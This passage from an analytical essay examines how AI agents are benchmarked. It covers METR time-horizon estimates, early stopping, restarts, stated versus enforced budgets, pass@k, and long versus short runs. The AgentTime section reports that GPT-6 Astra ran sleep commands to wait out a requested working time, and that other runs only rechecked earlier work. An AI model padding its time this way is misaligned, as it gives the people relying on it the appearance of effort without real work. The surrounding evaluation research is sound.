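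The new suite soon became too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls, so small changes in the sample can move the 50% point a long way. Cotra calls the benchmark nearly saturated. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

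An interval that wide also makes the growth rate uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in March 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart 11 months later. Going from one hour to 12 takes about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.1 months, which is close to the 89 days in the table. Replacing 12 hours with the two ends of the confidence interval gives a doubling time anywhere from 1.8 to 4.6 months.

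In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought her software forecasts had been much too conservative. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extends both below 15 hours and above 40, so the estimate can't show whether her forecast had already come true.

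METR extended the suite for its next measurement, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. (The update also covers tasks that call for judgment, where models do less well.)

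### Too few long tasks, and uncertain lengths

Only five of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 had measured human times, and METR estimated the times for the other 26. The suite also had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provided very little information about models with horizons near that length.

In a March analysis of these human times for METR (2026), Alexander Barry found that about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at 16 hours could easily take four. Tasks rank as the longest partly because they are long and partly because someone overestimated them, so the longest listed times are probably too high on average. That would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

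Barry tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the human times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The result suggested that frontier horizons should be about 30% lower, but any reduction from 0% to 60% was plausible.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort time horizons. A logistic curve has only two parameters, so to accommodate failures on easy tasks, the fit makes the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded on everything under 15 minutes, which made the curve steeper. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

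METR made a related mistake in its own fits until March 2026. Its software added a penalty that favoured shallow curves. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. AISI also used a penalised fit for its cyber horizons, so their exact values may depend on the strength of the penalty. The comparison between two caps should depend on it less.

METR leaves out people's failed attempts, which are censored in the same way as agents' runs that hit a limit. Thomas Kwa, who led the original paper, explains in a January 2026 note for METR that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He adds that treating failures as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured task lengths.

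*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a 29 November re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The true correction is probably smaller if many of the failures were irrelevant. The table compares the 28–47% increase with the results of Barry's analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
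|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 25% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for random error in human times | About 30% lower for frontier models (0–60% plausible) |
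| Include failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

These effects overlap, so an evaluator can't add them up. Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on the public tasks, which might otherwise have explained the first row. Barry found that nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks in which the agent has to optimise something, which Opus 4.6 does unusually well. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of statistical method.

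### Ten times longer isn't always ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. On that assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, which could bend but never fall:

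log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

α measures each model's ability, while β and f are the same for all models. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a version of METR's.

The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks of 5 and 25 minutes were about equally hard for the models, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. METR's trend since 2023 therefore starts in the flat stretch, and some of its early doublings probably took less improvement than the later ones.

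To check that the bend wasn't specific to the sample, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves on four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Two versions of their approach predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction barely changes the recent frontier estimates.

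Token caps will matter more as benchmarks add longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than 30 hours might not follow the straight line either, and they recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks. A token cap could itself bend the line. If agents run out of tokens on every 100-hour task, those tasks will look extremely hard in the plot, regardless of what the agents could have done with more tokens.

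### Which conclusions survive?

The long-run exponential growth is the most robust finding. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%, even though a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

Growth rates are more reliable than horizons because many errors cancel. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel, and its effect on the growth rate depends on the period measured. Suppose METR has the short tasks right but has overestimated the longest by a factor of two. Its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings, so one doubling in 13 would be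 spurious over the whole range. Over a rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, as many as one in four could be spurious.

The recent acceleration is therefore less certain than the long-run trend. Kwa, crediting his METR colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that human times for most long tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have assigned its strongest contractors to the hardest tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an average contractor, and growth would look slower than it was.

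Small differences in measured time horizon between models mean little. When Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether its true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

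Forecasts are even weaker. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth models to the version 1.1 data. The models fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. The November update adds evidence from longer tasks, but a close fit to past horizons still isn't enough to determine which growth path comes next.

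None of these re-analyses can measure the effect of METR's token limits, because they take its recorded successes and failures as given. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which should catch the worst cases, but it has to keep raising the limit for that check to succeed. Under the earlier example's assumptions, even the successful run that uses the fewest tokens needs about 43 million for a 30-hour task.

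## What happens when an agent stops early or is told its limit?

Many runs end before reaching their limit because the agent reports that it has finished and the harness accepts this. An average score at a 12-hour limit may therefore come mostly from runs that lasted three or four hours. The limit can still affect a run that ends early, because an agent that knows its limit may plan its work around it.

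### Most runs end before the deadline

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied runs that ended early on two benchmarks where agents can submit work for grading many times and the best grade counts. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a GPU, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models ran each task three times, and 665 of the 756 runs left complete records. FrontierSWE has 34 software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit, and its public data cover 1,517 runs by nine models.

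On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the deadline, at a median of 53% of the budget. FrontierSWE doesn't record why, but 98.5% of those runs ended soon after a graded submission, which suggests that the agents submitted their work and stopped.

AutoLab also reports on the agents' final messages. The agent claimed to have completed the task in 87% of the stops, and only 3% of the messages mentioned time. About 11% of the stops look like accidents. In these cases, the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

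### What the agents left behind

To see what makes an agent stop, Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task in the same 2.5% slice of the budget. This holds model ability, task difficulty and elapsed time fixed, leaving only differences between runs.

Within these groups, agents tended to stop soon after submitting work for grading, whether or not the work was better. They were also more likely to stop soon after their score had improved, but once the analysis accounts for the time since the last graded submission, neither recent improvement nor the current score predicts a stop. The last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs.

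For each run that ended early, the researchers then looked for runs in the same group that were still working and whose scores were within five points of its score. By the deadline, those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 on FrontierSWE (4.6 to 9.3).

The agents that kept going may have had better ideas left to try. When runs on AutoLab were matched more closely, including on recent gains and the time since the last improvement, those that continued still gained a further 4.7 to 8.4 points. This makes that explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody made the stopped agents continue. The reasons agents gave for stopping were also somewhat informative. Matched runs overtook agents that claimed to have reached an optimum or diminishing returns 24% of the time, compared with 46% for other claims of completion and 66% for accidental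 stops.

### When the next gain comes, and how large it is

One possible rule is to stop a run after an hour without improvement. On FrontierSWE, each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of a new best in the next step by 0.74. On AutoLab the factor was 0.92, which could be chance. The time since the last improvement didn't predict the size of the next one on either benchmark.

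The size of the next improvement depended on headroom, which is how far a run's best score was below the level other runs reach on the task. When a run was 10 points behind its matched runs, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. In one AutoLab example, two runs by the model GLM-5.2 had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7 points, and the run at 91 gained 1.0.

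Zheng and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Let π(x) be the chance of a new best in the next step after a dry spell of length x, μ(g) the expected size of that improvement at headroom g, and c the price the evaluator puts on a step, in points. Another step is worth taking whenever

π(x) × μ(g) > c.

Suppose c is 0.3. If an improvement is expected to add 20 points, the run should continue even after a long stall has cut the chance of improvement to 5%, since 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is above c. If an improvement is expected to add only 2 points, the run should stop even just after an improvement, when the chance of another is 10%, since 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is below c. The length of the stall changes the decision only when the expected improvement is between these extremes. A rule that stops every stalled run will therefore end some of the runs with the most left to gain.

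### How quitting bends the curve

A run that has ended can't improve, so it adds nothing to the slope of a curve of average score against time. If S(t) is the share of runs still working at time t and g(t) is their average rate of progress (a rate here, no longer headroom), then

slope at time t = S(t) × g(t).

On AutoLab, 81% of runs were still working between 10% and 35% of the budget, and they progressed at 98.3 points per full budget of time. The slope was therefore about 80. In the last 40% of the budget, 44% were still working at a rate of 20.5, for a slope of about 9. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in S accounts for

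ln(0.81 / 0.44) / ln(79.7 / 9.1) ≈ 28%

of the flattening. The rest came from slower progress among the runs that continued. A plateau on such a curve can thus be partly a record of agents quitting, which also makes the curve harder to extrapolate.

The same split changes the models' ranking. The table shows the points gained after the first 5% of the budget, divided by the declared time and, separately, by the time the agents worked.

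| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median budget used | Gain per declared budget (rank) | Gain per budget's worth of work (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
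| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 go from the bottom two places to the top two. Part of this is an artefact, since progress is fastest early on, when these two models did most of their work. But between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini ranked first and GPT-5.5 third, so they do seem to work fast. It is unknown whether they could have kept up that pace for the other four-fifths of the budget.

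### Restarting, tested on recorded runs

Zheng and colleagues had a grade for nearly every submission, so they could calculate what score a different harness rule would have produced. To simulate a restart, they cut off a recorded run at the chosen moment, spent the remaining budget on another recorded run of the same model and task, and kept the best grade.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab (points) | FrontierSWE (points) |
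|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits | One run, same declared budget | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after 20% of the budget without improvement | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Replace a working run at 10% of the budget | Letting it continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
| Restart on quitting, but return the last attempt | One run | −7.7 | −8.6 |

Restarting an agent after it quits works because it uses time the agent left unused, which averaged 26% of a task's budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. Restarts helped the agents that quit early most. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points with single runs and trailed it by 3.4 with restarts, although the 3.4-point difference could be due to chance.

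At equal agent time, restarting stalled runs did no better than single runs, several shorter runs, or restarting when the agent quit, each with its best settings. This was true whether the wait before restarting was 5% or 30% of the budget. A restart discards whatever the stalled run has built, and the new run has to redo that work.

A more elaborate rule did beat those alternatives by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE when runs used half a task budget on average. It restarts the agent after it quits, but uses headroom and elapsed time to judge when the expected gain no longer justifies the time, and then ends the run for good. The rule needs other models' scores on the same task, so it suits an established benchmark better than a new one.

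The simulated restarts draw on at most three recorded runs per model and task, which probably understates their gains, and they don't account for grading or setting up again. The FrontierSWE figures cover only the 724 runs with complete grades. Replay can't show what an agent would do if the harness didn't let it stop, and it assumes that an agent with three hours left would work just as it did with ten. Zheng and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that agents checked the clock in only 10% of AutoLab runs, but some newer models watch it closely.

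### The order of models changes with the limit

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result, with no pass mark, and the grader uses cases that the agent never sees. Six models tried every task at the full limit and at seven shorter ones, the shortest being 1/128 of the full limit. The instructions always stated the limit for that run.

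| Model | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 82–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 95–106% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 60–75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 95–106% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 56–94% |
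| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 74–103% |

(Runs can slightly exceed a limit because the harness checks it only between turns.)

An evaluator who stopped at 1/16 of the limit (half an hour on an eight-hour task) would rank Astra first, nearly seven points ahead of Fable 5.2, and Opus 5.5 fourth, well behind. At the full limit, Fable leads by ten points and Opus has caught up with both GPT models. The GPT models gained roughly five points with each doubling of the limit, while the Claude models' gains per doubling grew from about two points to about ten.

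The GPT models worked up to almost every limit, while the Claude models stopped on their own after using a fairly steady share of the limit. This is nearly the reverse of the AutoLab result, where GPT-5.5 quit earlier than almost any other model. The models, tasks and harnesses all differ between the two evaluations, so persistence is probably not a fixed trait of one company's models.

### Telling Opus it has longer

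Because Opus 5.5 rarely ran out of time, Cole and colleagues could test the effect of the stated limit separately from the effect of the cutoff. They gave the model the same task and tools and changed only the number of hours.

| Task | Limit | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | 8 hours instead of 4 | +14.3 | 8.2 to 20.7 |
| Aircraft design | 16 hours instead of 8 | +10.8 | 2.1 to 19.3 |
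| Storm-surge forecasting | 8 hours instead of 4 | +7.1 | 3.6 to 10.5 |

No run in these comparisons reached its limit. Each task had 48 runs with an eight-hour limit, and 38 of those on aircraft design and 40 of those on storm surges finished within four hours, so a four-hour cutoff would not have affected them.

A longer limit made Opus work more slowly and for longer. The aircraft task allows twelve test flights in a simulator, and Opus always used all twelve. The last flight came after a median of 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. Opus then usually submitted its design within about 20 minutes, often with hours to spare. With a sixteen-hour limit, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart and worked for 8.9 hours on average, up from 2.5 hours.

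GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft task and scored the same whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen.

For Opus on this task, then, the replay assumption fails, and so does any attempt to read a four-hour score off an eight-hour run. It may hold elsewhere. On designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's memory pages, Opus and Sol produced about the same result at the end of a half-length run as they had reached halfway through a full-length one. (These runs come from an experiment that also compared one long run with two shorter ones.)

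### When only the enforced limit matters

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) found the opposite pattern with models running on a small local computer. One set of tasks required building a working simulation of a power converter from a written specification. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, the main model passed 1 of 48 runs, and in 26 of the 48 it used all its tokens without changing the empty template. With 230,000 tokens and reasoning switched on, it passed 32 of 62.

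A larger local model also improved with the higher cap. In four of its runs, the instructions still stated a limit of 115,000 tokens while the harness enforced 230,000. All four passed, compared with one of eight on the same two tasks under the lower cap. Four runs can't rule out a small effect from the stated limit, but the enforced limit clearly accounted for most of the improvement.

The two studies are easy to reconcile. Opus could check the time and stopped well before the cutoff, so only the stated limit could affect it. The converter agents couldn't see how many tokens they had used, so they couldn't pace themselves, and most of the failed runs under the lower cap ended when they reached it.

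Li and colleagues then added the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result. The share of runs hitting the cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. Four runs without the count had hit the cap with a passing model already saved, but no run with the count did. The pass rate rose from 14 of 24 to 12 of 16, which could be chance, but energy use per solved task fell by about 40%.

### Can agents judge their own spending?

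Without help, agents are poor at predicting whether they can finish within a budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four environments, then showed each model the beginning of its own run and asked how much more budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, they usually still expected success after using 60% of the budget. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at these judgments (a correlation of about 0.35).

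Even so, ending a run when the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Two of the four environments capped runs at 3,500 tokens or fewer, so these figures may not apply to tasks that last all day.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to estimate time in minutes instead, on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The forecasts were mostly too high. GPT-5.6 Sol's were typically about three times the actual duration. Its estimates of elapsed time after a run were within about 7% when the record included timestamps. When the researchers removed the time cues, its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4. So the agents seem to work out elapsed time from the record rather than from any internal sense of it.

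In the same study, agents were told to work for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12 times as long on the same task and Fable 1.9 times as long. Fable adjusted its working time much more on open-ended tasks, which may be why its successor followed the limits in OWE-Bench so consistently.

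An agent can run for the requested time without making progress throughout. In 49 on-time Astra runs with readable records, all on tasks that required tools, the agent was still making progress near the end in only 11. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had run a sleep command to wait out the clock. Across the benchmark, the longest time request produced the same score as the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks and a higher score on about a quarter. Many of these tasks were short questions, which leave little to do with an extra 15 minutes.

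Showing an agent its remaining budget can help if it would otherwise stop too soon. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-research agents a budget of 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 searches and one or two visits per question, and answered 12.6% correctly. Showing it the remaining budget after every tool call raised this to 14.6%. With a budget of ten searches and ten visits, it raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%.

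They also tried refusing the agent's answer and telling it to use its remaining searches. This helped at first, but the gains levelled off, though this happened later if the agent could see its budget. Their fuller system, BATS, checks a proposed answer against each clue in the question, then accepts it, digs deeper or tries another approach. It scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, and 24.6% when it spent the rest of its budget on new attempts. The models are old, but the gain from these new attempts resembles the gain from restarting AutoLab agents that quit.

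### What to tell the agent, and when to refuse a stop

A harness should tell the agent the limit it enforces and keep showing how much is left, in the same unit. An agent that paces itself may be cut off partway through its plan if the stated limit is too high, or hurry and leave time unused if it is too low. Evaluators should report the stated limit, because it changed Opus's score by 14 points on one task. To measure the performance users will get, they should state the same limit users would.

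Whether the harness should accept an early stop depends on what the score is for. If a user would take the agent's first finished answer, the harness should too, unless the agent ended its turn by accident. In that case, it is fair to send a short prompt to continue. When the test is meant to measure what the agent could do, the agent shouldn't be able to leave most of its budget unused. If it stops early, the harness can start a fresh run or tell it to keep working, and should keep the best graded result either way.

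The evidence for restarting agents is better than the evidence for refusing to let them stop, even though it comes from replay. Zheng and colleagues cite two results for refusal, neither of which compares it with a restart. In EdgeBench, whose harness doesn't let agents stop, 31–43% of the gains models made between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. In Infrathon, a prompt to continue raised scores by 7–25% in three selected runs.

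Cole and colleagues came closer to testing extra time on finished work. They took 192 completed solutions to the concrete and memory-page tasks and gave each to a new run of the same model for another hour. Scores rose by half a point on average (−1.0 to 2.0), though Opus's scores on the memory-page task fell by about five points. But those solutions came from runs with a full four-hour limit, much of which Opus had used. An agent that quits a fifth of the way through, with a score well below what other runs reach, would probably gain much more from continuing.

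## Is one long run better than several short ones?

An evaluator with a budget of 20 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among several fresh starts. A long run gives the agent time to build on its earlier work. Short runs give it more chances to start with a good idea, but less time to finish each attempt. The better plan depends on how the chance of success changes as a run goes on and on whether anyone can tell afterwards which run succeeded.

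### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times. To estimate pass@k and pass^k, imagine drawing k of those n runs at random. The chance that the draw contains at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the chance that it contains only successes is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. With five runs, two of them successful, and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs. Three contain only failures and one contains only successes, so pass@2 is 0.7 and pass^2 is 0.1.

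The earlier formulas assume a known success probability. Using the observed rate of 0.4 would give 0.64 and 0.16, but that rate is only an estimate from five runs. Squaring it effectively lets the same run count as both members of a pair, which makes the two results look more alike than they should.

Pass@k suits work where the user can try several times and recognise a success, such as an attacker looking for a way into a network or a mathematician with a program that checks proofs. Pass^k suits work where every result must be right, such as issuing refunds to a company's customers.

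Evaluators should calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 50%. An agent that solves every task half the time has the same average success rate, but its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Let F(t) be the chance that one run succeeds within t tokens. With a total budget of B tokens, one long run succeeds with probability F(B). If the evaluator splits the budget among k independent runs, at least one succeeds with probability

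1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k.

To compare the two, let h(t) be the rate at which runs that haven't yet succeeded do so after t tokens, and let H(t) be the sum (strictly, the integral) of that rate from the start of the run to t. The chance of still having failed at t is then e^(−H(t)). The long run fails with probability e^(−H(B)), and all k short runs fail with probability e^(−k × H(B/k)). The long run is therefore better exactly when

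H(B) / B > H(B/k) / (B/k).

The left side is the average rate of success over the whole long run, and the right side is the average over the first 1/k of it. If the rate is constant, the two plans are equally good. If it rises throughout, because early work helps later, the long run is better. If it falls, because the agent gets stuck or gives up, several short runs are better.

Suppose a task needs 5 million tokens of groundwork, after which unfinished runs succeed at a steady rate of 0.2 per million tokens. With a budget of 20 million tokens, a single run has 15 million left after the groundwork, so its chance of success is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 15), or 95%. Two runs of 10 million have 5 million left each, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. Four runs of 5 million have none left, so their chance is 0%.

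Now suppose that any run still unfinished at 10 million tokens is stuck for good:

| How the 20 million tokens are spent | Steady rate after 5 million | Stuck after 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 20 million | 95% | 63% |
| Two runs of 10 million | 86% | 86% |
| Four runs of 5 million | 0% | 0% |

In the second case, two runs do better than one or four. More runs help only if each has time to get past the groundwork.

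*SEAR* (2026) found this pattern with agents that write programs to control simulated robots. It compared one 60-minute session with the best of three 20-minute sessions, doubling both times for one family of tasks. The result depended on how long a model took to reach its first success. Where a short session ended before then, splitting the budget lowered performance by 5 to 24 percentage points.

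### Ten runs on a tenth of the budget

McFadyen and colleagues made the same comparison on their five main benchmarks, taking the short runs' results from their recorded long runs. The table compares one run given the whole cap with ten runs that share it, using averages over six models.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Gain (points) | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
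| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23–30 million |

On the first two benchmarks, the agents have no tools and build nothing, so they lose very little by starting over. A single run also left most of its budget unused. When agents received no feedback, the harness ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench early because the agent kept giving the same answer. Splitting the budget across several runs was therefore bound to look good on these benchmarks.

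Most runs on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended the same way, yet ten runs added less than three points. This is probably because fresh runs there usually repeated the first run's result. More attempts make no difference if an agent always solves a task or always fails it.

The HealthBench gain is probably too large. The benchmark gives partial credit, so McFadyen and colleagues have to set a threshold for success, and the single-run figure of almost exactly 50% suggests that they used the median score. The language model that grades the answers also makes large errors in both directions. Because a task counts as solved if any of ten runs passes, errors in the agent's favour affect the result more than errors against it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check against two stronger models, so the 19-point gain there is much more reliable.

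On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. There were only twelve FrontierMath problems, so a single problem could account for some of these reversals. But the direction of the results fits the earlier evidence that newer models make better use of long runs.

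### Long runs on engineering tasks

The short runs in that comparison were only the beginnings of long ones. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used actual short runs. Its 25 tasks involve speeding up the software that trains and runs AI models. Operator tasks cover a single computation and last 12 hours. Module tasks, which cover one component, and system tasks, which cover a complete workflow, last 24 hours each.

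One experiment compared a full-length run with the best of two half-length runs and the best of four quarter-length runs on six of these tasks, at equal GPU-hours. The long run did best in nine of the twelve combinations of task and model. The best of four quarter-length runs reached 102.6% of the long run's score on operator tasks, 96.9% on module tasks and 77.3% on system tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on both operator tasks and one other.

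How long agents take to get most of their final score helps explain the differences between levels. Across the whole benchmark, the typical system-level run reached 90% of its final score after 41% of its time, or nearly ten hours, but a quarter-length run at that level stops after six. The typical operator-level run reached 90% after about three hours, which is how long a quarter-length run lasts at that level.

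Each model had only one long run per task, so individual wins could be luck. The four wins out of four on system tasks are better evidence, especially because the gap was so large. The harness also prompted agents to continue whenever they tried to finish early, so the long runs used time that agents elsewhere often leave unused.

Long runs also changed the ranking of the models. Hu and colleagues ranked six models on each task and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 to 100. After a quarter of the time, Astra led Opus by 84.0 to 79.2. By halfway, Opus led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the overall order of all six models stayed the same at the later points they checked. On three tasks, however, the leader at halfway did not finish first.

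Of the 150 runs in the main experiment, 135 improved in the second half. The median gain among those 135 runs was about 3%, but 33 gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without one, which is further evidence against restarting stalled runs.

### A randomised test of one run against two

The most careful comparison comes from Cole and colleagues, who tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five OWE-Bench tasks. In one arm, the agent had a single run with the full time limit. In the other, it had two independent runs with half the limit each, and the evaluator kept whichever scored better on the cases the agent could see. The final score came from hidden cases. Each arm had 48 repetitions for every model and task, making 1,440 runs in total.

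The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). The table separates the loss from halving the time from the gain from a second try. Its last column assumes that the evaluator could use the hidden cases to choose between the two short runs.

| Task | One full-length run | One half-length run | Better of two on visible cases | Better of two on hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
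| Extending a language model's context | 53.3 | 35.5 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Aircraft design | 52.1 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 46.9 |
| Concrete buildings | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Arranging a program's memory pages | 64.4 | 58.9 | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 36.0 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 37.9 |

Halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points on average, and choosing between two half-length runs recovered 4.0 of those points. Even a perfect choice would have left the short runs 3.4 points behind. The long run's advantage was largest on the tasks where halving the time lowered scores most. It disappeared on the last two tasks, where a half-length run did nearly as well or a second try made up the difference.

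These runs tested how agents behave under a shorter time limit, including whether they plan differently. Opus slows down when it has more time, so part of its loss came from the stated limit. Sol usually worked until its time was nearly up, and it also did better with one long run.

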